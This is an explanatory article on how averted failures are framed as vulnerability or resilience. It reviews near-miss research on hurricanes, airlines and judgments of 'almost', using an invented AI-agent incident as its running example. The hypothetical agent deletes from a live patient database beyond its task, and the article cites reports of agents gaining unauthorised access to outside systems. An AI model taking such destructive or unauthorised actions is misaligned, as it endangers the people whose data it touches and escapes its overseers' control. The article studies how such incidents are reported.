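# Vulnerability and resilience framing of averted AI failures

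## What is a near miss, and what does it mean to frame one as vulnerability or resilience?

A near miss is an event that had a real chance of ending in disaster but did not, at least partly by luck. Examples include a hurricane that weakens just before it reaches a city and a bomb that fails to go off. Near misses are awkward to describe because the same facts support both a frightening account and a comforting one.

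In this invented example, a newspaper and a hospital describe the same events involving an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on a computer without a person approving each step. The newspaper writes, "While clearing out a hospital's test database, an AI agent sent its delete command to the live database and almost erased 40,000 patient records, but its password had expired the night before." The hospital writes, "While clearing out a test database, an AI agent sent its delete command to the live database, but its password had expired the night before, which contained the incident with all 40,000 patient records intact."

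The newspaper has used a vulnerability framing, which describes a near miss as a disaster that almost happened and stresses closeness or luck. The hospital has used a resilience framing, which describes the same near miss as a disaster avoided and stresses safeguards or the absence of harm. The event is a contained AI incident, in which an AI system acts outside its intended limits but stops, or is stopped, before serious harm follows. The terms "vulnerability" and "resilience" come mainly from Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University, who ran experiments on near misses with hurricanes and other hazards well before AI agents became a concern.

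### What counts as a near miss

*How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) defines near misses as events "in which chance played a role in averting failure". *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015) is slightly stricter, requiring that the event had a non-trivial probability of ending in disaster and that the disaster was avoided "largely by chance". Neither definition covers a failure averted entirely by skill. The hospital case meets both definitions, because the password would still have worked if the agent had run a day earlier.

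Other fields use the term more loosely. *Close Calls in Cyberspace* (Van Steen, Wolbers and Del-Real, 2026) points to the European Union's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity, under which an event that could have compromised data or services is a near miss if it was prevented or did not materialise. That definition covers every virus that antivirus software catches. But when a safeguard stops a failure it was built to stop, that is mostly evidence that the safeguard works. If the hospital had set up the agent so that its password could never open the live database, the refusal would have been routine. The event would still be a contained AI incident, because the agent did something nobody wanted, but it would be hard to call it a near miss.

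The expired password sits somewhere in between. Suppose the hospital makes all passwords lapse after 90 days to limit the damage from stolen ones. The rule is a safeguard, but nobody designed it to catch a confused agent, and it was luck that the password expired when it did. Van Steen and colleagues describe a similar case, the "system passive" near miss, in which an attack fails because of an unrelated condition such as downtime or a version mismatch. They warn that organisations which rely on such outcomes may gain a false sense of security. Even a purpose-built safeguard can leave room for luck. If a filter misses one dangerous command in five, a command that it catches had a real chance of getting through.

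In *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a briefing note from a research centre at University College London, Mackie (2023) defines a false alarm as an event that does not occur after someone has issued a warning, and a near miss as an event without a warning that could have caused harm. If the hospital's monitoring software raises an alert about the agent, but the agent was making an authorised backup and no records were in danger, that is a false alarm.

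However, Mackie's condition that a near miss comes without a warning does not fit every case. In 1996 officials ordered evacuations in North and South Carolina for Hurricane Bertha and again for Hurricane Fran, but both storms came ashore in North Carolina and missed most of South Carolina. Barnes (2006), in *Public Perceptions of Flash Flood False Alarms*, calls these events near misses and false alarms in the same sentence. Both labels seem reasonable, because people in South Carolina had a warning and no storm but had also run a real risk of being hit. Observers may also disagree about which label fits. Sandman (2014), in a column on safety communication, writes that the public saw the 1979 partial failure of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant as a serious accident, while the nuclear industry saw it as a false alarm. He suspects that most safety professionals would see it as a near miss.

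Near misses also differ from minor accidents, which cause a small amount of harm. The National Academy of Engineering's *A Note on Definitions* (2004) suggests thinking of a near miss as "an almost complete progression of events", where one further event would have produced an accident. It uses "precursor" for any event in the chain that leads to an accident, and treats a near miss as a particularly severe precursor.

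One incident can be both a minor accident and a near miss. If the agent had erased eleven records before its password lapsed, the hospital would have suffered a small harm and narrowly escaped a much larger one. Something like this happened in the 2016 Bangladesh Bank heist, when thieves used fraudulent payment instructions to try to take nearly one billion US dollars. An employee at Deutsche Bank noticed the word "fandation" in place of "foundation" and asked about it. The query exposed the fraud and, according to van Steen and colleagues' figures, prevented additional losses of around $850–870 million. Some classification schemes cannot record such a case as both. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, has a coding field for the question "Was harm caused, or was it a near miss?", with 41 incidents under harm, 15 under near miss and 44 under unclear or unknown.

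A failure that testers provoke on purpose is not a near miss as long as the test stays contained. A red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weak points, might leave a working password where the agent will find it, on a copy of the database filled with made-up patients. If the agent deletes everything, the testers learn something useful about it, but no patient is at risk. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on security reporting for AI agents, refers to cases in which agents exceeded their intended boundaries and gained unauthorised access to external systems. If an agent does that during a test, it puts outsiders at real risk, and the event can be a near miss.

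AI governance has no settled vocabulary for near misses. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, reserves "AI incident" for events that lead to harm and uses "AI hazard" for events that could plausibly lead to an incident, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) sets out. The AI Incident Database includes "near harm" events in its definition of an incident, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026). The hospital case is therefore a hazard under the first definition and an incident under the second. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus as of July 2025 and adopted a working definition in which a near miss is any event that could have resulted in harm but did not. This breadth is sensible for a reporting system, where collecting too much is better than collecting too little. But the definition doesn't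 require luck to have played a part, and it covers many events that came nowhere near disaster. The phrase "contained AI incident" uses "incident" in the wider sense, which doesn't require that anyone was harmed.

### What "almost" commits a writer to

Every use of "almost" implies an averted outcome, the specific worse result that the incident could have led to. In the newspaper's report, that outcome is the loss of 40,000 patient records. A headline reading "AI agent almost causes catastrophe" would leave readers to imagine what the outcome might have been.

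The averted outcome depends on what would have happened next, which is often harder to establish than what did happen. If the password had worked and the hospital copies its live database every night, it would have lost a day's entries and faced some hours of disruption. Without copies, the loss would have been permanent. Worse outcomes tend to require more things to go wrong. A patient might have died after receiving the wrong drug, but only if a doctor had needed the missing record, the patient had an allergy, and nobody asked about it.

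A related quantity is the conditional probability of disaster, which is the chance that an incident of a given kind, once it has begun, ends in disaster. In the hospital's case, it is how often the records are permanently lost when an agent sends a delete command to a live database. A single escape is weak evidence of whether this probability is high or low, though in ordinary speech "almost" suggests that it is high. For the hospital, perhaps nobody knows it even roughly.

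### Three things that "framing" can mean

In the research literature, "vulnerable" and "resilient" often describe how a reader interprets a near miss rather than how a writer words it. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, an essay on her work with Tinsley, sorts near misses by whether people see the system as vulnerable or resilient afterwards. A writer can encourage one reading, but readers also have their own leanings. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a questionnaire that measures these leanings. The study started with 21 items and 298 respondents and kept ten items. The scores helped predict how people responded to a near-miss disaster scenario.

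Sources also differ on what "resilience" means. Sandman explains a resilient near miss as one where "you did a good job of preventing the accident", and a vulnerable one as one where dumb luck prevented it. Dillon puts more weight on people escaping without damage, which can make a system seem resilient whether or not anybody did a good job. Woodier et al., in a review of near misses in safety-critical industries, describe resilience as "got away with it", which sounds like luck. The hospital could produce a resilience framing by praising its password rule, or just by reporting that it lost no records. There is no obvious reason to expect both versions to influence readers equally.

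The word "framing" itself covers at least three practices, and evidence about one does not automatically carry over to the others.

**Rewording** keeps the facts and changes the language. The newspaper's and the hospital's sentences are nearly a pure case, except that by writing "almost", the newspaper also makes a claim about what would have happened. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, distinguished near misses that people interpret as "disasters that did not occur" from those that people interpret as "disasters that almost happened". Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, relayed this distinction to computer security readers. People often take the distinction to be one of wording alone.

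**Selection** means choosing different true facts from the same event. The newspaper might report that nobody noticed the delete command for six hours. The hospital might leave that out and report that it keeps nightly copies. Both accounts are true, but a reader of only one would miss a fact relevant to the danger. Sandman is describing selection when he says the two kinds of near miss are really two ways of seeing the same near miss, depending on whether the information stresses resilience or vulnerability.

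**Addition** gives one audience everything the other gets, plus something more. Dillon writes that a near miss which highlights possible harm "adds information" that counteracts the reassuring effect of an escape. Dillon and Tinsley's 2015 experiment had this structure. Some participants read about an earlier near miss with no negative consequences, and others read about one with salient negative information. There was also a control group, which in these experiments learns nothing about any earlier near miss.

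Adding information makes an experiment's results harder to interpret than rewording does, because readers who worry more may be responding sensibly to a new fact rather than to a turn of phrase. Such an experiment can show that a fuller account of a near miss changes minds, but not that replacing "contained" with "almost" would do the same. The control condition matters because without it, a gap between the two groups could mean that the vulnerability version raised concern, that the resilience version lowered it, or both.

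### Perceived risk, and what a communicator wants to change

Perceived risk is how dangerous people feel or judge a hazard to be. Calculated risk combines the probability of an outcome with the harm it would do. If the hospital's engineers put the yearly chance of losing the live records at 1 in 500 and the cost of rebuilding them at $2 million, the calculated risk is an expected loss of $4,000 a year. A nurse who reads the newspaper's account may feel much less safe than a colleague who reads the hospital's, even if neither has changed their estimate of how likely a loss is.

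Dillon and Tinsley built their account of near misses on this distinction. They argued that people who learn of a near miss can come to feel safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the chance of failure. They speculated that felt risk comes from association, while statistical risk comes from applying rules. Dillon later wrote that she and her colleagues believe the effect comes from how people perceive the danger or the consequences rather than the likelihood, but this is not established. People's probability estimates can also be wrong. *Decision science perspectives on hurricane vulnerability*, which draws on phone surveys of residents in the path of four hurricanes between 2010 and 2012, lists gaps between objective and subjective probabilities among the obstacles to self-protection.

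A communicator may not care about perceived risk for its own sake. A weather service wants people to leave their homes, an advocate for AI regulation wants support for a law, and a researcher may only want readers to believe something accurate. Beliefs, protective action and support for policy are separate outcomes, and a description can change one without changing the others.

Research on warnings distinguishes believing a warning from acting on it. Barnes lists six steps, taken from earlier work by Mileti and Sorensen, in which a person hears a warning, understands it, believes it, sees that it applies to them, confirms it, and then acts. In Barnes's own survey of 419 people living in or beside Denver's floodplains, 77% rejected the idea that they would trust later warnings less after one or even two false alarms or close calls. This is reassuring about attitudes, but most people who were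 mailed the survey did not answer it, and Barnes cautions that people may not do what they say they will. Dillon adds that people's preparations depend partly on what their neighbours decide.

The relevant action also depends on the audience. Van Steen and colleagues cite a study of ransomware, in which attackers lock a company's data and demand payment. Investors in the study valued companies more highly after a near miss than when there had been no attack. It may be reasonable for an investor to buy shares in a company that has just fended off an attack, but a customer who read the same news and became less careful with passwords would be making a different kind of decision.

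Support for policy resembles the hurricane case even less. Someone in the path of a storm can evacuate or put up shutters. Most people who read about an AI agent in a hospital cannot protect themselves in a comparable way, although the hospital's managers can, by taking away the agent's access. An ordinary reader can favour or oppose a rule, and that choice depends not only on fear but also on whether the rule would work, what it would cost, and whether the people enforcing it seem competent. A reader could be thoroughly alarmed by the newspaper's account and still oppose a licensing law because they expect regulators to botch it.

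## What did the experiments on near misses find?

Dillon and Tinsley co-wrote the five papers, dating from 2008 to 2015, that contain the main experimental evidence on vulnerable and resilient near misses. Their most consistent finding is that people who learn of a harmless near miss take fewer precautions than people who learn of no near miss. It is much less clear that stressing the danger in a near miss makes people more careful than hearing of no near miss. The results fit better with the idea that it only restores their usual level of caution.

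### Lucky managers

In the first study of their 2008 paper, Dillon and Tinsley asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager. Depending on the version, the manager's decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the near-miss manager about the same as the successful one, and rated both significantly differently from the manager whose mission failed.

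This is an example of outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out rather than by whether it was sensible at the time. If two managers skip the same safety inspection and only one loses a spacecraft, their decisions were equally bad, and the results differed only by chance.

Participants seem to have sorted missions into those that worked and those that didn't, and to have put the near miss with those that worked. People rarely see everything a manager did, so a failed mission is some evidence of carelessness they couldn't observe directly. But using outcomes as evidence in this way doesn't explain the result. Something goes wrong in a near miss too, so a person who judged this way should rate the near-miss manager below the one whose mission ran smoothly.

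The study compared outcomes rather than wordings, so it isn't direct evidence about framing. But it suggests that a bare account of a near miss may already act as a resilience framing. If the hospital in the earlier example reported only that its agent had sent a delete command and that no records were lost, many readers might think the episode went fine, even though the report didn't praise the password rule.

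Dillon and Tinsley then had participants make their own decisions rather than judge someone else's. In one experiment, participants managed a vehicle's daily operations in a computer simulation and had to weigh the risk of damage to its wheels. Student participants received payoffs. According to the online supplement, the near-miss group and the comparison group saw the same data on failures, but the near-miss group also read one extra paragraph. The near-miss group was more likely to choose the riskier option. They also perceived less risk, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure, as the previous section described.

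### Hurricanes and stated odds

*Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) extended the question to natural hazards, with one study on flood insurance and another on evacuation. In the insurance study, people who had information about an earlier near miss were less likely to buy cover. According to a press release on Newswise, those who did buy cover chose less of it.

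The pattern held both for members of the general public and for a group that the paper's abstract describes as individuals with specific interests in risk analysis and natural disasters. The press release calls this group experts, but people can be interested in disasters without being skilled at estimating their risks, so the result is weaker evidence that expertise offers no protection than the press release implies. Still, this group might have been expected to judge better than the general public, and it responded in the same direction.

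The press release also describes participants as having "experienced" a near miss, while the abstract mostly describes them as people with near-miss information. This matters because someone who has lived through a storm has more to go on than someone who has read a paragraph about one. These experiments are mainly evidence about how people respond to accounts of near misses, so they are more relevant to the wording of news reports than to what survivors of real storms do.

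In the evacuation study, the researchers varied the statistical probability of hurricane damage and still found a strong effect of near-miss information. This helps rule out the explanation that people rely on earlier escapes only because they don't know how dangerous a storm is, since people who have been told that the chance of damage is, say, 30% have less need to guess. The result fits Dillon and Tinsley's earlier proposal that a near miss changes how dangerous something feels more than it changes the estimated odds.

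However, the design doesn't rule out learning. A homeowner could accept that 30% is right for the coast as a whole and still conclude from three undamaged roofs that their own house is unusually sturdy, and they might be correct. Dillon and colleagues regard the lower perception of risk as inappropriate. Whether it is a mistake is a separate question from whether the effect exists, and depends on what the earlier escapes showed about the hazard.

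### Disasters that almost happened

Earlier experiments had compared people who knew of a near miss with people who didn't. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) focused on the distinction between two ways of interpreting a near miss. They report that people who interpret it as a disaster that did not occur underestimate later danger and make riskier decisions, such as doing nothing to reduce the hazard. They also report that interpreting it as a disaster that almost happened counters this effect and encourages more mitigation.

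The researchers found this pattern in three settings: a household deciding whether to evacuate for a hurricane, Caribbean cruises during hurricane season, and deep-water oil drilling. They also tested populations with different levels of real expertise in the hazards. This variety makes the finding more convincing, because a family deciding whether to evacuate and an oil company deciding whether to keep drilling have very different things to lose. A pattern they share is unlikely to come from a peculiarity in how people think about evacuation. However, the hazards vary less than the decisions, since two of the three settings involve hurricanes.

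Experimenters can't directly assign someone an interpretation of a near miss, but they can give people different information and hope it leads to different interpretations. In *Near-Misses and Future Disaster Preparedness*, Dillon, Tinsley and Burns (2014) noted that the United States changed many of its policies after the September 11 attacks and Hurricane Katrina, and asked what happens after events that fall short of disaster. Their answer was that people who saw the system as resilient prepared less, and that seeing it as vulnerable countered this. The paper's main addition to earlier work was to measure what shapes the interpretation and how the interpretation relates to perceived risk and later preparedness.

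Cause and effect are harder to separate when an experiment measures how people interpret an event than when it assigns them information about it. Suppose two people read about a bomb that failed to explode. One already worries a lot about terrorism, sees the failed bomb as a sign of vulnerability, and stocks up on emergency supplies. The other rarely thinks about terrorism, sees the same event as a sign that attacks tend to fail, and buys nothing. Their interpretations would predict their behaviour well even without influencing it, because how much each person already worried about terrorism would explain both.

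### Comparing vulnerable near misses with silence

A vulnerable near miss may make people take more precautions than they would with no near-miss information, or it may only prevent the drop in precautions that a resilient near miss would cause. The invented figures below show three possible results of a hurricane study with 100 households in each group.

| Possible pattern | Households evacuating with no near-miss information | After a resilient near miss | After a vulnerable near miss |
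|---|---|---|---|
| Partial recovery | 60 | 45 | 53 |
| Full recovery | 60 | 45 | 60 |
| Boost | 60 | 45 | 72 |

In all three patterns, more households evacuate after a vulnerable near miss than after a resilient one, so a researcher who compared only those two groups would see a benefit each time. But only in the last row do more households evacuate after hearing about the vulnerable near miss than would have if they had heard nothing.

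The clearest published comparison comes from the first experiment in Dillon and Tinsley's 2015 paper, *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*. Participants who had read about a harmless near miss were less likely to protect themselves from a hurricane threat than those in the control condition or those who had read about a near miss with salient negative information. Dillon and Tinsley do not claim in their summary that the negative information pushed people above the control condition. Full recovery seems the natural reading because they contrast both of these groups with the one that read about a harmless near miss, but their wording also allows the other two patterns.

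Peter Sandman reads the research the same way in *Warning, or False Alarm* (2015), a column for industrial hygienists in The Synergist. He writes that resilient near misses substantially reduce precautions, while hearing of a vulnerable one leaves people roughly as willing to take precautions as if they had heard nothing. He concludes that safety officers who use a near miss as a lesson are unlikely to succeed, and should at least stress its vulnerable side.

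The other papers don't contradict him. "Counter", the verb in both the 2012 and 2014 abstracts, could describe any row of the table. "Encourage more mitigation" sounds closer to a boost, but it doesn't specify more than what. Robin Dillon, writing as Dillon-Merrill, is similarly careful in *How near misses influence disaster decision-making*. She says that people with vulnerable near-miss information are more likely to act than people with resilient information, but she doesn't say they are more likely to act than people with none.

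The evidence for full recovery is weaker than Sandman's confident summary suggests, because failing to find a difference between two groups doesn't show that they are the same. Suppose that 60% of people would really evacuate with no near-miss information and 70% would after a vulnerable near miss. With 50 people in each group, a standard statistical test would miss this difference about four times in five. Detecting it four times in five would take roughly 350 people per group. A difference would also be hard to find if nearly everyone in the control condition already planned to evacuate, because even a very effective account of a near miss could then raise the figure only slightly.

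Which comparison matters also depends on the communicator's choice. If people will hear about the near miss anyway, the useful comparison is between the vulnerable and resilient versions, and the research supports using the vulnerable version to get people to take precautions. For a safety officer deciding whether to publicise an event that nobody has heard of, the comparison with the control condition matters more. The expected gain in precautions from publicising it may be close to zero, and a listener who takes the event as a sign of resilience could become less careful than before.

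### New facts or new words?

The materials in these experiments generally differed by more than whether they said "almost happened" or "did not happen". In the 2015 experiment, for instance, the vulnerable version added negative information that the harmless version lacked. The experiments therefore generally don't show that the change in wording alone makes people act differently.

Suppose one group reads that a hurricane passed over their street last year and their house was undamaged. Another group reads the same thing, and also that a falling tree crushed the neighbour's parked car. If the second account leads more people to evacuate, the reason could be that it makes the earlier storm seem like a disaster that almost happened. But the crushed car is also evidence that storms on this street can bring down trees, and responding to that evidence would be sensible however the writer phrased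 it.

The same problem affects the comparison between a resilient near miss and no information. In the vehicle experiment, the near-miss group read a paragraph that the comparison group did not, which is unavoidable because researchers can't tell people about an earlier near miss without giving them information. The resilient group may therefore have received some evidence of safety, just as the group that read about the crushed car received some evidence of danger. If so, the drop in precautions is partly a response to that evidence, and researchers can't attribute all of it to a comforting tone.

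A cleaner design would use four versions of the hurricane story, two of which mention the crushed car. Within each pair, one version would say that serious damage to the house "did not happen" and the other would say that it "almost happened". If evacuation rose only when the car was mentioned, the added fact would explain the increase. If it rose with "almost" whether or not the car was mentioned, the wording would have an effect of its own. Adding an unimportant detail to the versions without the car, such as the time the storm arrived, would also help by keeping all four the same length.

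Because of the confound, these results are much stronger evidence about what the previous section called selection and addition than about rewording. They support the idea that a newspaper can influence readers by reporting that nobody noticed the hospital agent's delete command for six hours. Studies that vary only the closeness of the escape or the role of luck come closer to testing the effect of rewording.

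### Optimism, and messages meant to offset it

In their 2015 paper, *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, Dillon and Tinsley also considered two explanations for why a harmless escape reduces precautions: risk propensity, which is a person's general willingness to take chances, and general optimism. Risk propensity was stable across the groups, so a near miss did not seem to make cautious people more willing to take chances. Optimism did vary. They report that people who escape without obvious cues of damage feel more optimistic and take less protective action.

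Optimism statistically *mediated* the effect of the near miss, meaning that the information changed optimism, optimism predicted protective decisions, and this path accounted for at least some of the link between the information and the decisions. This kind of analysis is limited because an experimenter can control who reads which story but not who feels optimistic. Some other reaction, such as a weaker mental image of the danger, might both raise optimism and lower preparedness. Optimism would then appear to lower preparedness when it was only a side effect of that reaction.

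It is also a little strange that a story about a hurricane changed people's *general* optimism, which sounds like a lasting trait. The questions may have measured a temporary mood instead. If so, the effect of reading about a harmless near miss might fade within days, and an experiment in which people decide a few minutes after reading would overstate its effect on their decisions when the next storm arrives. But people who live through repeated escapes could have their good mood renewed each time.

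The press release for the 2011 paper suggests that people may need explicit teaching to counteract their gut feelings, because people given the same facts about cost and probability make different decisions depending on their past experience. In the second study of their 2015 paper, Dillon and Tinsley tested whether messages about a hazard's risk offset the influence of near misses. In a related project for US security and emergency agencies, Dillon-Merrill, Shiffman and Tinsley tested "risk inoculation" messages against control conditions. In psychology, inoculation usually means warning people about an influence in advance so that they can resist it.

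Neither summary reports whether the messages worked. This matters because a message that corrects false reassurance without making the event sound worse would be more useful to an honest communicator than a frightening story. The project aimed to reduce "disproportionate fear and dread" as well as to raise concern, and a message meant to raise concern could cause too much fear.

### Airlines, wildfires and other real near misses

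All five papers share two authors, and no unconnected team seems to have published a repeat of the three-way comparison between vulnerable, resilient and no near-miss information. Dillon and Tinsley repeated the pattern in new settings, which makes it less likely to be a fluke but does less to rule out the influence of one team's habits in writing scenarios. Evidence from real near misses can partly make up for the lack of independent replication, although none of it isolates the effect of wording.

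The largest body of field data comes from aviation. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) examined how US airlines could keep getting safer when fatalities had already fallen to 0.003 per 100 million passengers, leaving few accidents to learn from. It covered 64 airlines from 1990 to 2007. According to The Enterprise's *BYU study airlines don't learn enough from near miss incidents*, airlines improved their safety after their own and other airlines' accidents, but learned from near misses only when there were obvious signs of risk.

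Much as in the laboratory, airlines seem to treat incidents that look dangerous as warnings and those that look harmless as normal operation. Peter Madsen, an organisational researcher at Brigham Young University, told The Daily Universe (*BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety*, 2016) that near misses people consider benign "might be slipping through the cracks". He also said airlines pay more attention to near misses than any other industry in the world, so the problem could well be worse elsewhere.

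But nobody randomly assigned airlines to have frightening or harmless-looking incidents. An incident with obvious signs of risk may really be more dangerous and so deserve more attention. Regulators and pilots may also push harder for changes after it. Airlines also have to choose which incidents to investigate. Madsen says in a university release on Newswise that studies find crews make at least one potentially hazardous error on 68% of commercial flights. For an airline with 1,000 flights a day, that would be about 680 flights to investigate each day. Ignoring most of them could be poor learning or sensible triage. To tell which, one would want to compare how often the neglected kinds of incident and the kinds that airlines acted on later led to accidents.

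The definition of a near miss also matters here. Georgetown University's account of the study quotes the International Civil Aviation Organization's definition, which includes any occurrence short of an accident that affected or could have affected the safety of an aircraft's operation. Madsen and his co-authors add that near misses could have been worse without good fortune. Some of the events will have depended on luck, but in others a routine check may have worked as intended. An airline that learned little from a routine check would not be making the mistake the experiments describe.

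Tinsley has since argued that many, if not most, man-made disasters follow near misses, and that organisations often fail to learn from them because of poor leadership and basic psychology. The history of disasters alone is weak evidence for this. Sandman points out in his column for The Synergist that investigators almost always find earlier near misses after an accident, but nobody catalogues the near misses that led nowhere. If one storage tank explodes after ten near misses, we can't tell whether they were a warning sign without knowing whether the tanks that never exploded had ten as well.

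Evidence from natural hazards fits the experiments less well. In 1996, South Carolina had evacuations for Hurricane Bertha, which missed the state, and for Hurricane Fran, which threatened it later in the same season. Dillon-Merrill recounts that Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter looked for a "cry wolf" effect and did not find one. The premature evacuation for Bertha played only a minor role in people's decisions about Fran. One possible reason is that people facing a real second storm also have forecasts, official orders and boarded-up shops to consider. Participants in an experiment have little besides the scenario to go on, so a paragraph about an earlier near miss may influence them more.

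*Risk perceptions and mitigation behaviors of residents following a near-miss wildfire* compares residents' views before and after a fire that came close. Their perception of risk fell significantly, as the experiments would predict, but their intentions to take nine different protective actions increased. The researchers describe the fire as both a "let-down" and a "wake-up call".

This may have ordinary explanations. A wildfire burns up fuel, so the remaining danger may have been lower. The residents may also have learned what protective work involves, and intending to clear brush is easier than clearing it. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat perceived risk as a measure of action. If the researchers had asked only how dangerous people thought wildfires were, they would have concluded that the near miss made residents complacent, but asking only about plans would have led them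 to the opposite conclusion.

Medical staff in radiation oncology, who treat cancer with radiation, see near misses in which "we avoided failure" and "we nearly failed" are both true. Jung et al. (2021), in *Resilience vs. vulnerability*, found that staff don't process and report all of these events equally. The researchers studied psychological safety, the shared belief that a person can speak up without being punished, as one influence on reporting. If staff don't report a near miss, the rest of the hospital can't learn from it, however the people who saw it interpreted it.

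NASA employees and contractors had rated lucky managers like successful ones, but research that Madsen co-wrote found conditions under which the agency recognised near misses more often. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* reports that recognition rose when people emphasised a project's significance, and when leaders emphasised safety relative to other goals such as efficiency. This is evidence that the habit of counting near misses as successes can change, and that what leaders stress beforehand may matter as well as how someone describes the event afterwards.

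## Does stressing closeness or luck raise perceived risk?

A vulnerability framing can stress how close an event came to disaster or that luck prevented it. The experiments on hurricanes and oil drilling mostly compared whole accounts, so they are poor evidence about which emphasis raises perceived risk.

Closeness and luck often occur together, but they don't have to. If a reliable filter had stopped the hospital agent's delete command a fraction of a second before it ran, that would have been a close call involving little luck. If the agent had instead lost its network connection by chance an hour before it would have reached the live database, that would have been lucky, but few people would call it close. The expired password in the original example involved both closeness and luck.

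The evidence is stronger for closeness than for luck. People tend to judge that a disaster was likely when it seems to have been close. It is much less clear that mentioning luck raises perceived risk, and some people may take it as good news.

### What makes a disaster feel close

In *Propensities and Counterfactuals*, first published as an article in 1990, Kahneman and Varey (2008) examined statements of the form "X almost happened", which they call close counterfactuals. They argue that a statement like "the agent almost erased the records" states a fact about the actual past, that things were close to turning out differently. An ordinary counterfactual, such as "if the password had still worked, the agent would have erased the records", names a condition that a reader can dispute. "Almost" may be persuasive partly because it names no condition and sounds like a plain report, which gives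 the reader less to check.

Kahneman and Varey also distinguished two kinds of probability. In *Understanding "almost"*, Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum (2016) explain them with a footballer taking a penalty. A *disposition* is the probability of an outcome before the episode begins, so a reliable penalty taker has a strong disposition to score. A *propensity* is the probability as it changes during the episode. Once the ball is heading for the post, even the best player's shot has a propensity to miss. Kahneman and Varey argued that judgments of "almost" depend mostly on propensity, and that people neglect a disposition when nothing in the situation supports it.

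If they are right, "almost" can apply to an event that was extremely unlikely. For example, an agent might send a delete command to the wrong database once in a million tasks. When it does, the records are briefly in danger, and "almost" describes that danger. A reader can't tell from the word how often such tasks go wrong.

Judgments of closeness also depend more on causes than on physical distance. Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum showed 40 people eight diagrams of a boy throwing a ball toward a target area, some with a wall in front of the target, and asked how far they agreed that the ball "almost reached" the target. A low throw that rolled along the ground and a high throw could stop at the same spot by the wall, but the high throw needed only slightly more force to clear it, while the low one needed much more. Predictions based on the extra force required had a correlation of 0.94 with people's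 ratings, compared with 0.82 for predictions based on distance. That gap is modest for eight diagrams, but the wall also lowered ratings more for low throws than for high ones, as expected if closeness depends on causes.

By this standard, the hospital came close to losing its records, because it would have lost them if the task had run a day earlier. A patient's death would have required several more changes, so "almost killed a patient" should sound wrong to most people, even though it describes the same event.

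The order in which people learn the facts matters too. In *The effect of dynamic proximity cues on counterfactual plausibility* (Covey and Zhang, 2014), 82 students bet real money that three coins would match. Anyone who lost was one coin away from winning. Some students saw the coins stop one at a time. When the mismatch came on the last coin, these students agreed more strongly that they could have won. Their chance of winning had risen from 25% to 50% once the first two coins matched. Among students who saw all three coins stop together, the position of the mismatch made no significant difference.

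The coin experiment comes closer to testing presentation alone than the hurricane experiments did, because a losing set of coins is the same however people see it. A reporter could similarly follow the delete command to the live database and reveal the expired password only in the last line. However, Covey and Zhang found no evidence that feeling closer to a win changed how much students bet next. The students had also missed a prize rather than escaped a harm, and people may react differently to the two.

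### When "almost" is a poor guide to probability

Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum doubted that people ignore what they expected beforehand. Their first attempt to show otherwise failed, because telling people whether the boy usually hit the target didn't affect their ratings. They then tried a stronger version with darts, showing 40 people a player's practice throws next to a single test throw. People leaned toward "almost hit" rather than "missed" when the test dart landed near the centre, but also when the player had practised badly. When the dart landed far from the centre, 15 of the 40 leaned toward "almost hit" if the player had practised badly, and 5 did if the player had practised well.

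So people seem more willing to say that something almost happened when they did not expect it. They might say "almost" more readily about a hospital with a spotless record than about one where agents misbehave every week, although the second hospital is more dangerous. But the experiment measured which description people preferred, and they may have preferred "missed" for a good player simply because it is more newsworthy.

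"Easily could have happened" may track probability better than "almost happened". The Psychonomic Society's *May the odds be ever in your favor!* discusses research comparing the two. In four experiments with a total of 1,228 people, judgments of "almost" depended more on whether an outcome was possible at all than on gradual changes in its probability. Going from impossible to possible affected judgments of "easily could have" like any other change in probability. Propensity influenced both kinds of judgment, but the effects were comparatively small, which fits poorly with Kahneman and Varey's account. A writer who wants to convey that the odds were bad would therefore do better with "could easily have erased" than with "almost erased".

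### From feeling close to seeming likely

Stressing closeness may raise perceived risk, because people often confuse how close an outcome came with how probable it was. *When the unreal is more likely than the real* (1998), by the psychologist Karl Halvor Teigen, reports five studies of how people judge, after an event, the chance that it would have gone differently. They relied heavily on how close the other outcome came, though they could have tried to recall what had seemed likely beforehand. After a narrow win, people sometimes rated the chance of losing as higher than the chance of winning. A one-goal win is decent evidence that two teams were evenly matched, but it doesn't seem to show that the losing team was the favourite.

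In *The proximity heuristic in judgments of accident probabilities*, Teigen (2005) reports that the proximity heuristic, a rule of thumb by which a disaster that looks close seems probable, can lead people to exaggerate the chance of death in risky situations. In two experiments, people sometimes gave a higher probability of death after a near-accident than after an actual accident. In another, they considered near-accidents at least as good as real accidents for predicting future disasters, even though near-accidents were less serious and more frequent. The heuristic also influenced how people prepared to avoid a disaster.

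The hurricane studies, in which an earlier escape led people to take fewer precautions, don't necessarily contradict these findings. A homeowner who reads that three storms left the house undamaged may not learn whether any of them came close to damaging it. Readers have little basis for applying the proximity heuristic unless the account mentions a sign of near damage, such as the roof starting to lift.

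The judgments also differ, because much of Teigen's evidence concerns how likely disaster was in the episode itself, while the homeowner has to think about the next storm. A driver who skids to a stop at the edge of a ravine may believe that death was very likely that evening and still feel safe driving home the next day, especially if the driver credits quick reflexes. The experiment on predicting future disasters suggests that closeness can also raise perceived future risk, but it is only one of the six experiments.

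### How the sense of closeness fades

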